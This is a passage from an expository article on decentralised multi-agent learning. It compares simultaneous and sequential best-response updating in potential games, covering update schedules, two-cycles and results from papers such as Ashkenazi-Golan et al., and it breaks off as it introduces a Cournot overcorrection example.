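# Simultaneous and sequential updating in decentralised multi-agent learning

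## What updating in turn and updating at once require of agents

Multi-agent learning is the study of several agents (programs, robots, firms or people) that adapt their behaviour in a shared environment. The learning is decentralised when no central controller chooses for the agents, so each works from its own goals and information. Every model of such a system must assume either that the other agents keep their behaviour fixed while one changes its own, or that they change theirs at the same time.

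Suppose two programs exchange files, and each can write in format A or format B. Each program earns 1 if the formats match and 0 if they differ, because neither can then read the other's files. One program starts with A and the other with B, and each can see the other's choice before revising its own. If they revise in turn, the first switches to the other's format, and the formats match. If they revise at once, both switch, so the formats still differ.

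Taking turns looks like the better arrangement, then, but somebody or something has to decide whose turn it is, and a decentralised system has nobody to do that. *Simultaneous Best-Response Dynamics in Random Potential Games* (Ashkenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and Plumb, 2025) argues that updating at once is "a more plausible model of strategic adaptation in decentralised multi-agent systems" because it needs no central coordination on the order of updates. The premise is easy to accept, but how strongly it supports the conclusion depends on what else each way of timing the updates requires of the agents.

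### Games, best responses and potentials

A game has players, a set of actions for each player, and a payoff function for each player that gives a number for every combination of actions. The file-format problem is a game. Dodwadmath and Maghsudi (2025), in *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use a slightly richer one, the textbook "battle of the sexes". Players X and Y each go to a movie or to a ballet. Both would rather go together than apart, but X prefers the movie and Y the ballet. In each cell X's payoff comes first:

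| | Y: movie | Y: ballet |
|---|---|---|
| **X: movie** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **X: ballet** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

A strategy is a player's rule for choosing actions. It can be a fixed choice, such as "always go to the movie", or a set of probabilities, such as tossing a coin to choose between two actions. Machine learning researchers usually say "policy", because in their field the rule depends on what the agent has seen so far. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2026) defines an agent's policy as a mapping from its own history of actions and observations to its next action. For example, a warehouse robot's policy could be "if the aisle is blocked, wait; if it is still blocked, turn round".

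A best response is the action that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the others are currently doing. If Y is at the ballet, X's best response is the ballet, which gives X a payoff of 1, compared with 0 for the movie. Heinrich, Jang and colleagues (2021), in *Best-response dynamics, playing sequences, and convergence to equilibrium in random games*, write player i's best response as bᵢ(a₋ᵢ), where a₋ᵢ stands for the other players' actions.

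A pure Nash equilibrium is a combination of actions in which no player can gain by changing their action alone. The battle of the sexes has two, one with both players at the movie and one with both at the ballet. Some games have none, such as a game by James Jordan used in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2003). Three players stand in a circle, each with two options, and each wants to choose differently from the next player around the circle. All three cannot do this at once, so at every combination at least one player wants to switch.

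A potential game has a single function of the joint action, the potential, that changes by the same amount as a player's payoff whenever that player alone switches action. The battle of the sexes is a potential game. One potential for it equals 2 when the players are together at either place, 1 when each is alone at its own favourite, and 0 when each is alone at the other's favourite. Every solo switch in the table changes this potential and the switcher's payoff by the same amount. X and Y disagree about where to go, so players in a potential game need not have identical interests.

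Ashkenazi-Golan and co-authors use a narrower definition, uᵢ(a) = Ψ(a) + cᵢ, where Ψ is the potential and cᵢ is a constant for each player, so all payoffs rise and fall together. X and Y would not satisfy it. Their paper describes this definition as equivalent to the classical one, which Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley gave in 1996, but the classical one lets cᵢ vary with what the other players do. The mistake does not affect agents that best-respond, because a player comparing its own actions holds everyone else's fixed, so the extra term cancels. It would matter for claims about how well off the players end up.

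The last term, "uncoupled", describes a learning rule in which the way a player changes its strategy depends on its own payoffs but not on those of others. Hart and Mas-Colell let the player see what the others are doing, and remark that this is much easier to observe than why they are doing it. Best-responding is uncoupled, since X needs to know Y's current strategy but not Y's payoffs. A rule is coupled if X and Y use both players' payoffs to work out an equilibrium and then move towards it.

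A learning rule is uncoupled if a player's updates do not depend on the other players' payoffs, so best response is uncoupled whether players update in turn or at once. Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues call simultaneous best response uncoupled and explain this as doing without both the others' payoffs and "any need for coordination". But updating without an agreed order is a different property from uncoupledness and needs its own argument.

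### Moves and updates

A move is one action in one round of play. An update, or revision, is a change in the strategy that produces the actions. Two chess programs move alternately in every game, but they update simultaneously if both retrain overnight on the day's games. Conversely, two people playing rock-paper-scissors move simultaneously but update in turn if only one at a time rethinks their habits.

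Research on learning agents freely combines simultaneous and sequential steps. In the standard model of a cooperative team, which Amato's textbook lays out, all agents act simultaneously at every step, each with only a partial view of the situation. Some training methods for this model still update the agents sequentially, freezing all the policies but one while that agent learns a best response, then moving to the next agent.

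Dodwadmath and Maghsudi study a Stackelberg game, in which a leader acts first and followers see the action before they respond. Their agents also learn in turn. In another version with the same order of moves, all the agents learned at once and usually settled on similar solutions.

Going first can be good in one sense and bad in the other. If X leads in the battle of the sexes and commits to the movie, Y's best response is to come along, and X collects 2. Now let the two move simultaneously every evening and revise their habits in turn, starting from the evening when each went alone to its own favourite. Whoever revises first gives way. X sees Y at the ballet, joins Y there, and earns 1 while Y earns 2. (Had each started at the other's favourite, revising first would have paid.)

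People understandably confuse the order of updates with the order of moves. In the simplest learning models, a strategy is a single action that the player repeats until revising it, so every update is also a move. Heinrich and co-authors therefore call the order of revision the "playing sequence".

The word "asynchronous" causes more confusion because it can describe either strict turn-taking or timing that nobody controls. *Interbank Lending Games* (2026), a model of lenders and borrowers in the market between banks, uses it for lenders who revise one at a time. Jaggard, Schapira and colleagues (2015), in *Dynamics at the Boundary of Game Theory and Distributed Computing*, noted that game theorists often use the word to mean only that not all players act at every step. In distributed computing, the study of networked computers that cooperate without a common controller, an asynchronous system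 is one in which nobody controls the timing. For agents that revise whenever they happen to, "unsynchronised" is safer.

### Five update schedules

An update schedule is the rule that determines which agents may revise at each step. Jaggard and colleagues define it as a function that assigns to each time step t a set of agents σ(t), possibly empty. The agents in the set revise together, and all the others keep what they have. The schedule is fair if it never permanently stops giving any agent its chance. With n agents, the schedules that matter most are these:

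| Schedule | Who revises at step t | Agreed order? | Common rounds? | Must nobody else be revising? | Actions a reviser responds to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rotation | Agent 1 + (t − 1) mod n | Yes | No, a "finished" signal will do | Yes | The others' current ones |
| Random turns | One agent, drawn afresh each time | No, but a shared draw | No, a "finished" signal will do | Yes | The others' current ones |
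| All at once | Everybody | No | Yes | No | Everybody's from the round before |
| Random subsets | A randomly drawn group | No | Yes | No | Everybody's from the round before |
| Self-chosen times | Whoever decides to | No | No | No | Whatever is visible at that moment |

Fixed rotation requires a turn order that every agent accepts and a way for each agent to learn that its predecessor has finished. Heinrich et al. call it the clockwork sequence, but it does not require agents to have a clock.

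**Random turns** replace the list with a random draw that all the agents must trust and whose result they must all learn. They can arrange this easily by agreeing once, beforehand, on a random seed, a starting number from which every agent computes the same "random" sequence of names. Amato describes a similar technique for a different purpose, in which agents that cannot see one another's records agree on a seed so that each looks up its own part of the same past episode. He acknowledges that methods that coordinate on seeds sit in a grey area between decentralised learning and learning with central help.

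Agents can take random turns without a scheduler to draw who goes next, provided that each revision takes no time and the others see it immediately. *Zero-sum revision games* (Gensbittel, Lovo and colleagues, 2018) studies players who may revise only at random moments, which come from a separate Poisson process for each player. In a Poisson process, events occur at a constant average rate, and the time since the last event doesn't affect when the next one occurs. Two independent processes of this kind produce events at the same instant with probability zero, so players revise one at a time, and if the rates are equal, each player is equally likely to be next.

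Agents that revise at independent random times mostly take turns if they are few and revise quickly, but they often overlap if they are many or slow. Suppose that ten agents each revise once an hour on average and that a revision takes a minute. The chance that another agent starts revising before a given agent has finished is 1 − e^(−9/60), or about 14 per cent. With a hundred agents, it is 1 − e^(−99/60), or about 81 per cent.

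**Random subsets** of agents can revise together, which gives schedules between one at a time and all at once. *From Game-theoretic Multi-agent Log Linear Learning to Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes several versions of log-linear learning, a rule under which a reviser picks better actions with higher probability instead of always taking the best. In the standard version, one random player revises at each step. In a looser version, a group drawn from a probability distribution revises together. In the independent version, each player independently decides at random whether to revise, so the players need to share only the timing of rounds. If ten agents each revise with probability one in ten, exactly one revises in about 39 per cent of rounds, none in 35 per cent, and two or more in 26 per cent.

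The draws that decide who revises need not be independent from one round to the next. *Penalty-regulated dynamics and robust learning procedures in games* (2013) lets the revising group follow a Markov chain, so that who revised last affects who revises now. Its long-run analysis uses each player's average rate of revision. In *The logit-response dynamics*, Alós-Ferrer and Netzer (2010) are more general and allow any specification of who may revise when, to study how much the equilibrium that players settle on depends on that choice.

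With **self-chosen times**, agents don't share a round either. Each agent decides when to update, so one may update while another is still preparing to. These schedules require the least of agents, but can still impose some requirements when agents have to learn by trial and error.

That is because the table assumes that a reviser can see what the others are doing, which it often cannot. Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel (2023), in *Unsynchronized Decentralized Q-Learning*, consider agents that observe the state of the environment, their own actions and their own costs, but never the actions of others. Such an agent cannot compute a best response directly. It has to estimate one by trying actions over many interactions, and the estimate is meaningful only if the others' behaviour does not change in the meantime.

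Earlier methods therefore had the agents agree on exact update times t₀, t₁, t₂ and so on. The agents hold their policies fixed during the learning phase between two update times, and all revise them at the end of it. The agreed schedule takes the place of observing other agents, which other methods rely on. Yongacoglu and co-authors consider this agreement demanding when agents choose their settings locally or communicate them over noisy channels. Their own algorithm lets each agent choose its phase lengths, but every phase must last at least some number of steps T and at most a fixed multiple of T. Otherwise, a few agents with short phases could keep disrupting an agent with a long one.

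Best-responding agents have the same fixed points under every schedule in the table. *Competitive One-Step-Ahead Control of Friedkin–Johnsen Networks* (2026) shows this in a model of rivals who try to steer opinions in a network. Its two update protocols correspond to the Jacobi and Gauss–Seidel methods for solving systems of linear equations. Under the parallel (Jacobi) protocol, each player computes its new action from everybody's previous actions. Under the sequential (Gauss–Seidel) protocol, the third of five players uses the new actions of players one and two and the previous actions of players four and five, who have not yet updated. Once no player wants to change, new and previous actions are identical, so both protocols have the same fixed points. However, one protocol may converge where the other does not, and the order of updates can affect which equilibrium the agents reach.

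### The price of taking turns

Updating n agents in turn takes n steps, while updating them all at once takes one. If each agent needs a learning phase of 10,000 interactions before it can revise sensibly, ten agents updating in turn need 100,000 interactions to get one revision each. Choosing agents at random takes even longer, because some are drawn twice before others are drawn at all. On average, it takes n(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n) draws for every agent to get a turn, which is about 29 for ten agents and 519 for a hundred.

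The efficiency of updating in turn depends on whether one counts revisions or rounds. *From State to Link-Register Model* (2026) explains that distributed computing separately counts the total number of individual revisions and the number of rounds, where a round is the time the slowest participant needs to act. Ten agents that revise at once make ten revisions in one step. If computation is the main constraint, updating in turn takes no more computation per revision, and each agent works from fresher information. It performs badly when waiting is the main constraint, and gets worse with every agent that joins.

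Turn-taking is also fragile. Jaggard and colleagues recall the intuition behind a result of Fischer, Lynch and Paterson on computers that try to reach agreement, which is that a participant cannot tell whether a silent participant has failed or is just slow. If agent 4 goes quiet in a rotation, agent 5 can wait, but then the whole system may wait forever. If agent 5 instead goes ahead after a time limit, agent 4 may resume and revise alongside it, so there is no longer a guarantee that only one agent revises at a time.

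Who sets the order matters, because the order can decide the outcome. When X and Y are each alone at their favourite, each would like the other to revise first. Ashkenazi-Golan and co-authors report a similar finding by Collevecchio and colleagues on randomly generated two-player potential games, where the equilibrium the players reach depends, in effect, on who updates first. Agents with a stake in the outcome may not agree on an order. Dodwadmath and Maghsudi object to schemes in which agents pick their own leaders by vote or prior agreement, because these schemes presuppose cooperation that self-interested agents may not offer. Their objection is about who moves first, but it applies equally to who revises first.

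### Who does the scheduling

A scheduler is any person, program or agreed rule that decides which agent updates when. In most experiments, the researcher simulates all the agents on one machine, and the scheduler is a loop that visits them one after another. The agents don't need to communicate to coordinate their turns there, so the scheduler is easy to overlook. Amato notes that letting agents learn best responses one at a time leads to a local optimum, a joint policy that no agent can improve alone. He still rules the method out for fully decentralised learning, because the agents would have to communicate whose turn it is. He discusses it instead among the methods that train agents together, with central help, before they act alone.

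Outside the simulator, a mediator can set the order of updates. In Dodwadmath and Maghsudi's system, a trusted central entity picks the leader at each stage to keep the agents' returns fair, and it also coordinates the learning. Agents 1 to N update in order, and the mediator updates last, before the next round begins. The agents do not have to agree on an order themselves, but the system is no longer decentralised because it relies on a central entity.

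A scheduler can do more than prevent collisions. One version of the dynamics in *Interbank Lending Games* always gives the turn to the lender with the most to gain from revising, which the paper notes can be read as centralised coordination. This coordination is demanding because whoever selects the lender has to compare the gains of all the lenders. Each lender's own best response remains uncoupled, but the rule that picks the lender is not. *Schedulers, Potentials and Weak Potentials in Weakly Acyclic Games* treats a more general possibility. From every starting point in a weakly acyclic game, some sequence of single-player improvements leads to an equilibrium, although other sequences may cycle. The right scheduler can guarantee that play reaches an equilibrium by forbidding certain moves.

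The schedule can also come from a protocol, such as the shared seed or the agreed phase lengths. In the theory of distributed systems, the scheduler is a "daemon", a formal assumption about which timings are possible. A node is "enabled" if one of its rules applies, which for a best-responding agent means that it would gain by changing. The central daemon picks exactly one enabled node at a time, the synchronous daemon picks all of them, and the distributed daemon may pick any nonempty set. An unfair distributed daemon may pass over one node forever, as long as some other node is enabled. A guarantee that holds under the unfair distributed daemon also holds under the other daemons.

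Simultaneous updating is only one special case of the possible timings, and not an especially safe one. *A Taxonomy of Daemons in Self-Stabilization* (2011) surveys timing assumptions for systems meant to recover from any starting state, and notes that more synchrony can make more things impossible, since a protocol may fail to settle because all the agents act together.

### What updating at once takes for granted

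Written out, the rule that Ashkenazi-Golan and co-authors analyse is

aᵢ(t) = the action that maximises uᵢ(·, a₋ᵢ(t − 1)).

In simultaneous updating, every player best-responds at round t to what the others did at round t − 1. The players need no order of turns, but they do need a common clock, because all of them must finish round t − 1 before any starts round t, and none may respond early to a neighbour's new action.

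Agents can take turns without a schedule. If the two programs with different file formats each check the other's format once an hour, one on the hour and the other at half past because they were switched on at different times, they match after the first revision. They would keep swapping formats forever only if they revised in step, each before it could detect the other's change. A lack of central control is not enough to cause this, but it can happen without a clock, for instance when both programs respond to the same event or when revisions take so long that they are bound to overlap.

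Amato warns that every decentralised method in his chapter assumes that the agents run the same algorithm and update at the same time on the same data. Without this, methods that have convergence guarantees lose them, though they may still work well in some settings. Jaggard and co-authors made the same criticism of game theory in general. They object that its results on learning assume, explicitly or implicitly, that players' behaviour is synchronised, sequentially in some papers and simultaneously in others, even though there may be no central coordinator to synchronise them.

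The rule also requires each player to know its own payoffs completely and observe every opponent's last action, a limitation that Ashkenazi-Golan and co-authors acknowledge. Agents that lack this information have to fall back on learning phases, and they must agree on when those phases end for the phases to be strictly simultaneous.

In a footnote, and with a grain of salt, Hart and Mas-Colell proposed a "Coordination Conservation Law", which holds that coordination must enter either through the learning process or through the kind of equilibrium one accepts. They had payoffs in mind, but something similar seems to happen with timing, because agents who update simultaneously no longer need an agreed order but do need agreed rounds. The argument that simultaneous updating is more plausible compares it with updating in a coordinated order, which does require more coordination. The comparison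 leaves out agents who revise at times of their own choosing, and who need neither an agreed order nor agreed rounds.

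## Why best responses settle when agents take turns and can cycle when they do not

Agents in a finite potential game always reach a Nash equilibrium if they best-respond in turn, but they may never reach one if they best-respond simultaneously, even when they all want the same thing.

### Why taking turns works

The proof that best responses settle when agents take turns goes back to Monderer and Shapley's 1996 paper. It assumes that agents revise one at a time and switch only if doing so raises their payoff. Because the other agents stand still during a switch, the potential rises by exactly as much as the switching agent's payoff, so the agents can never return to a combination of actions they have left. A finite game has finitely many combinations, so the switching must stop. It can stop only when every agent has had a turn and found nothing better, which means the agents have reached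 a pure Nash equilibrium.

This argument holds for any order of turns, as long as every agent keeps getting turns. Heinrich and colleagues call the order essentially irrelevant to whether best responses converge in potential games, although it matters enormously across games in general. The agents also don't need to know the potential, which is used only to show that their separate improvements cannot cycle.

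Now let two agents switch together, one from a to a′ and the other from b to b′. Each has checked its switch against an action that the other is about to drop. If P is the potential, then

P(a′, b′) − P(a, b) = G₁ + G₂ + I.

G₁ and G₂ are the gains that the two agents were counting on, P(a′, b) − P(a, b) and P(a, b′) − P(a, b), and both are positive. The last term is

I = P(a′, b′) − P(a′, b) − P(a, b′) + P(a, b),

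which measures how far one agent's switch changes the value of the other's. Nothing in the definition of a potential game prevents I from being negative and larger than the two gains combined. The potential can then fall or stay level, so the agents may come back to where they started. If I is zero or positive, as it is for agents whose choices do not affect each other, they can safely switch together.

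### An example with two actions

Suppose that a row agent and a column agent each choose A or B. Both earn 2 if they both choose A, 1 if they both choose B, and 0 if they differ:

| | Column: A | Column: B |
|---|---|---|
| **Row: A** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Row: B** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The agents always receive the same payoff, so that payoff serves as the potential. The two equilibria are (A, A) and (B, B), with the row agent's action written first.

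If the agents start at (A, B) and revise simultaneously, the row agent sees B and switches to B, while the column agent sees A and switches to A. They are now at (B, A). In the next round, each responds to the other's new action, and they return to (A, B). They cycle like this forever and earn 0 in every round. In the formula above, the row agent would gain 1 by switching alone and the column agent would gain 2, but I is −3, so the potential does not change.

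If they take turns instead, they settle after one revision, and the order determines which outcome they reach. If the row agent goes first, it switches to B, and both earn 1 from then on. If the column agent goes first, it switches to A, and both earn 2. Both agents would therefore prefer the column agent to go first. In the battle of the sexes, by contrast, X and Y each wanted the other to revise first. The shared preference for the column agent to go first does not affect the outcome, because best-responding agents do not look ahead. A row agent with the first turn still switches to B, and neither agent can then gain by switching away from (B, B) on its own.

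Lee, Livanos and colleagues (2018) remark in *Resource Allocation Game on Social Networks* that the battle of the sexes can cycle in the same way under simultaneous play. In their own game, which does not seem to have a potential, people divide a limited amount of time among their contacts, and each pair meets for the shorter of the two times proposed. Best responses converge to an equilibrium if the players take turns in any order, but simultaneous best responses cycle in an example from the paper.

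### Two chains that never meet

With two agents, simultaneous best response amounts to two separate turn-taking processes running side by side. In the row-first chain, the row agent responds in round 1 to the column agent's starting action, the column agent responds to that choice in round 2, the row agent responds again in round 3, and so on. The remaining choices form the column-first chain, which begins with the column agent's response to the row agent's starting action. The chains never affect each other, because each agent's action depends only on the other agent's action in the previous round.

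In the example, the row-first chain starts from the column agent's B and contains only B's, while the column-first chain starts from the row agent's A and contains only A's. In every round, the two agents play actions from different chains, so their actions never match.

The two chains are the paths that the agents would follow if they took turns, one with the row agent going first and the other with the column agent going first. By the potential argument, each chain settles at an equilibrium. If both settle at the same one, the agents stay there. If they settle at different equilibria, (x, y) and (x′, y′), the agents alternate for ever between (x, y′) and (x′, y). So in a two-player potential game without ties, simultaneous best responses settle if both turn orders lead to the same equilibrium, and otherwise repeat every two rounds. Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues use the same split into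 chains to prove that cycles cannot be longer than two rounds.

Ties would break the argument, because an agent with two equally good responses might choose the one it is already playing. That action belongs to the other chain, so the two chains would start to influence each other.

Karelas, Lugosi and Zhang (2026), in *Cycle structure of best-response dynamics in random bimatrix games*, use a picture that makes this easy to see. They draw a dot for every action of each agent and an arrow from each dot to the other agent's best response. Agents that take turns move one token along the arrows, and agents that update at once move two tokens. In a potential game, each token ends up hopping between two dots that point at each other, and such a pair is an equilibrium. (Karelas and colleagues call the pair a "2-cycle", which should not be confused with the two-cycle of simultaneous play.)

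When the agents have identical payoffs, both joint actions in the cycle give them less than either equilibrium does. At (x, y′), they would reach the equilibrium (x′, y′) if only the row agent switched to its best response, and (x, y) if only the column agent did. They reach neither because both switch at once, which takes them to (x′, y), the other joint action in the cycle.

### Which equilibrium the agents reach by taking turns

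In the two-action example, the agent that revised first gave up its starting action, and the other agent's starting action decided the outcome. Collevecchio, Mimun and colleagues (2024), in *Basins of Attraction in Two-Player Random Ordinal Potential Games*, show that this holds generally for two players. They study ordinal potential games, in which the potential must move in the same direction as the switching player's payoff, but not necessarily by the same amount. The row player goes first and replaces its starting action with its best response to the column player's, so its own starting action does not affect what follows. The order of moves therefore determines whose starting action counts.

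Collevecchio and colleagues then ask how good the resulting equilibrium is. They give each player K actions, rank the outcomes at random, and let K grow. Such a game has about K/2 pure equilibria, and players who take turns reach one of them within 2K steps. On average it ranks about 0.22K from the top, only slightly better than the 0.25K expected of an equilibrium picked at random. With 50 actions, the players would typically end up around the eleventh best of 25 equilibria.

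The best equilibria attract more starting points than the worst, but not many more. Near the top of the ranking, an equilibrium attracts an average of 2.7 of the column player's K starting actions. Near the bottom, it attracts barely more than one, which is the column player's own action in that equilibrium. A scheduler that only lets agents take turns can therefore guarantee that they agree, but it does little to make them agree on a good equilibrium.

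The players also usually settle in far fewer steps than the limit of 2K. Karelas and colleagues study random games in which both players have the same payoffs and n actions each. They show that the longest path along the arrows has about log n / log log n steps, which grows very slowly with n. The average number of paths with k steps is approximately 2n/k!, where k! is the product of the whole numbers up to k. With 50 actions each, a game therefore has on average less than one five-step path. With a million, the longest path has only about nine or ten steps.

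### How often two agents cycle

Whether simultaneous updating usually cycles depends on how often the two chains reach different equilibria. Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues answer this for random potential games, in which they draw the potential of each combination of actions independently from a continuous distribution. Their theorem concerns two players with m actions each. For any ε between 0 and 1, if m is large enough, simultaneous best responses enter a two-cycle within

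log ε / log(3/4)

steps, with probability at least 1 − ε. For ε = 0.05, this means that the players have a 95 per cent chance of being in a two-cycle after about ten steps. The number of steps does not grow with the number of actions.

The chains stop so quickly because each soon reaches a payoff that is hard to beat. In the row-first chain, the row agent takes the best of about m payoffs, and the column agent compares it with about m new ones. The best payoff overall is equally likely to be in either batch, so the chain stops there with probability one half. If it continues, the best of about 2m payoffs is compared with about m new ones, and the chain stops with probability two thirds. At the next step, the probability is three quarters.

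The proof uses only the fact that one chain stops with probability at least one half and the other then stops with probability at least one half. Each step therefore has at least a one-in-four chance of finishing, which gives the 3/4 in the formula. (The appendix divides ε among three sources of error, so its formula is log(ε/3) / log(3/4), about four steps more than the theorem states.) Multiplying the actual chances gives far fewer steps than either formula. The probability that a chain is still reaching a new action at its k-th step is about 1/k!, which is one in 720 at the sixth step. This agrees with the path count that Karelas and colleagues derived by a different method.

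The proof is harder because the steps are not independent. Agents look at some payoffs more than once, and an action that lost a comparison in an earlier round is less likely to win one later. Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues deal with this by analysing an artificial process in which agents may not go back to old actions, except the one they played two rounds earlier. They then show that the artificial and real processes are increasingly likely to coincide as m grows. The bounds in this part of the proof are loose, and for ε = 0.05 they require thousands of actions.

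The chains can still meet at the same equilibrium by luck. But there are about m/2 equilibria and the chains start from unrelated actions, so the chance of this shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/m, and is a few per cent with 50 actions. Agents with more actions to choose from are therefore less likely to settle.

The cycle also lowers the agents' payoffs. Suppose that each agent has 50 actions and that payoffs are drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An equilibrium payoff is then the highest of the 99 payoffs in its row and column, which averages about 2.5. The payoff from a mismatched combination is close to an ordinary draw, so it averages about 0. Agents in the cycle therefore earn about as much as they would by choosing at random, even though they respond optimally in every round.

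### What the simulations add

Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues ran simulations to find out whether the result needs thousands of actions, whether it needs identical payoffs, and what happens with more players. For each combination of actions, they drew the players' payoffs from a normal distribution with a chosen correlation between any two players. They varied this correlation in steps of 0.05 from 0, where the players' payoffs are unrelated, to 1, where they are identical.

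| Players | Actions each | Games sampled | Result when payoffs are highly correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 10,000 | Two-cycle in at least 90% of games from a correlation of 0.9 |
| 2 | 500 | 1,000 | Two-cycle in at least 90% of games from a correlation of 0.75 |
| 3 | 50 | 1,000 | Nash equilibrium, with probability near 1 |
| 3 | 100 | 1,000 | The same |
| 4 | 50 | 1,000 | The same |

With two players, 50 actions are enough for two-cycles to predominate, even when the payoffs are not identical. The correlation at which two-cycles predominate falls as the number of actions rises, and the two chains of best responses may explain why. Mimun, Quattropani and Scarsini (2022), in *Best-Response dynamics in two-person random games with correlated payoffs*, consider games in which each of player B's payoffs equals player A's with probability p and is drawn independently otherwise. They prove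 that for any p above zero, players who take turns best-responding reach a pure equilibrium with a probability that approaches 1 as the number of actions grows.

The split into two chains does not require a potential, so it applies to their games as well. If each chain reaches an equilibrium, simultaneous play must end in a cycle of at most two rounds. So with enough actions, even a small overlap between the players' interests should rule out longer cycles. Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues model partial overlap differently, with a normal distribution, so this argument explains their result without proving it.

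The results for three and four players are the opposite of those for two players. At high correlations, simultaneous best responses nearly always reach an equilibrium. With three players and a correlation of at least 0.9, they do so in under 100 iterations.

Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues also compared simultaneous best response with softmax policy gradient, a common method in reinforcement learning. An agent using policy gradient keeps a score for each action, chooses higher-scoring actions with higher probability, and repeatedly adjusts the scores to raise its expected payoff. In three-player games with 50 actions and correlations of at least 0.85, simultaneous best response converged about a thousand times faster. With 100 actions, it was between a thousand and ten thousand times faster. Policy gradient often needed several thousand iterations and ended with slightly higher payoffs, but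 its average payoff over the whole learning period was well below what best-responding agents earned once they had settled.

The speed comparison is somewhat biased in favour of best response. A best-responding agent must know all of its own payoffs in every iteration, whereas an agent can run policy gradient using only the rewards it receives. The number of iterations a gradient method needs also depends on its step size. The factor of a thousand may therefore not hold for agents that learn by trial and error.

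The findings about cycles and convergence apply more widely than those about payoffs. A best response depends only on how an agent ranks its own actions, so the same cycles occur in every ordinal potential game with the same rankings, even if the payoffs differ.

### Why a third player changes the result

With three players, the chains disappear because each player responds to the actions of two others, who were themselves responding to different pairs of actions. If two players start to alternate between actions, the third player's best response usually changes from round to round too, which breaks the other two players' cycle.

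A rough calculation suggests how simultaneous play can reach an equilibrium. With three players, 50 actions each, and randomly drawn payoffs that are the same for every player, there are 125,000 combinations of actions. As long as play keeps reaching new combinations, each one is an equilibrium with probability 1/148, because its payoff must be the highest of 148, counting its own and the 147 that one player could reach by switching alone. With probability about 1/100, exactly one player wants to switch. That player then switches alone, as if the players were taking turns, and the result is an equilibrium in about three cases out of five.

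Together, these chances imply a wait of perhaps 60 to 80 rounds, which fits the simulated figure of under 100. If play moved through the 125,000 combinations at random, it would take over 400 rounds on average to repeat one and begin a cycle. As the number of actions m rises, the time before a repeat grows in proportion to m to the power 1.5, faster than the wait for an equilibrium, which grows in proportion to m. Convergence should therefore become more reliable with more actions, as Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues observed. This is only a plausibility argument, because it treats each new combination as an independent draw, which is not quite true.

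Consider three programs in a line, where the middle program exchanges files with the other two, which do not exchange files with each other. Each program earns 1 for every neighbour that uses the same format. This is a potential game, with the number of matching links as its potential. If the middle program starts with format A and the others with format B, and all three revise at the same time, the middle one switches to B and the others to A, and they keep swapping for ever.

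Adam, Dahleh and Ozdaglar (2012) study games of this kind with any number of players in *On Threshold Models over Finite Networks*. Each player on a network chooses between two actions and earns a payoff for every neighbour it matches. The paper proves that, whatever the network and the starting actions, simultaneous best responses end either at a fixed point or in a cycle of length two, in which some players never change and the rest switch every round. With n players, reaching either takes at most a constant times n² steps.

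Their proof extends the idea of two chains. It transforms the network into a larger one with two sides, where each player has one copy for even rounds and another for odd rounds. Updating everybody at once in the original network then becomes updating one side and then the other. Since no two players on the same side are neighbours, updating a whole side has the same effect as updating its members one by one. The method relies on each player's payoff being a sum over its neighbours. A freely drawn three-player game does not have this structure, because the value of an action depends on the combination of actions the other two play.

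Real systems of agents may resemble either model, and the number of agents alone does not determine which. Agents that have a few options and interact in pairs, such as programs choosing between two standards, are close to the network games, in which cycles persist however many agents there are. Agents that choose among many options, and whose results depend on what all the others do, are closer to the random games, in which three agents are enough for play to settle.

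### What is proved and what remains open

Even in games where simultaneous updating works well, agents may never settle under some other schedules. Jaggard and colleagues prove this for agents that ignore their own past actions and respond to a limited memory of the others' actions, which includes best-responding agents without ties. If such agents could settle in two or more places, some fair schedule and starting position will keep them from ever settling. Every pure equilibrium is one of these places, since best-responding agents that start there stay there. A random three-player potential game with 50 actions per player has about 845 pure equilibria, so it almost certainly has such a schedule.

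Jaggard and colleagues call a history of play "committed" if every fair schedule from that point on leads to the same final state. They show that if there are several possible final states, some histories are uncommitted, and that any uncommitted history can be extended to another uncommitted history in a way that gives any chosen agent a turn. An adversary who controls the schedule can therefore give every agent infinitely many turns without the system ever committing.

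In a potential game, this adversary has to make at least two agents revise together again and again. If the joint revisions ever stopped, the agents would be taking turns, and the potential would guarantee that they reach an equilibrium. The theorem describes the worst case, so it does not imply that such a schedule is likely when nobody controls the agents' timing. But a designer who wants to guarantee convergence has to restrict the timing or change how the agents respond.

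No guarantee exists yet for three or more players who all update at once, even in typical games. Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues prove their result for two players and only simulate games with three and four. They conjecture that the pattern continues with more players but leave the proof to future work, and nobody appears to have published one as of December 2026.

The closest later work addresses different questions. *Game connectivity and adaptive dynamics in many-action games* (2026) covers games with any number of players and many actions, but its payoffs are all drawn independently, so the games usually have no potential. Karelas and colleagues prove results about two players who take turns best responding, and they list the three-player case as an open problem even for that schedule.

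The theory for two players is nearly complete, and in it the agents are stuck in a cycle that they could escape if just one of them delayed its update. Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues expect a small random disturbance to be enough to break the cycle. *Independent Lazy Better-Response Dynamics on Network Games* (2016) bounds the expected time to converge in coordination games on networks when each player revises only with some probability.

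## Overcorrection, and how small steps and random delay reduce it

Simultaneous updating can also make agents overcorrect. When many agents notice the same gap between the current situation and a better one, each may act as though it had to close the gap alone, so that together they overshoot. One driver who leaves a jammed road for an empty one gets home sooner, but if every driver switches, they jam the other road.

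Agents can reduce overcorrection without a scheduler by taking small steps that close only part of the gap at each update, or by waiting a random time before updating, so that few of them update together. In either case, it helps if each agent knows roughly how many others are responding to the same gap.

### Firms that all adjust at once

The standard example is the Cournot model, in which a few firms sell the same product and each chooses how much to produce. The price falls as total output Q rises. In the simplest version the price is A − Q, where A is a constant, and each unit costs c to make. If the other firms together produce R, a firm's best response is (A − c − R)/2. At the equilibrium, each of n firms produces (A − c)/(n + 1).

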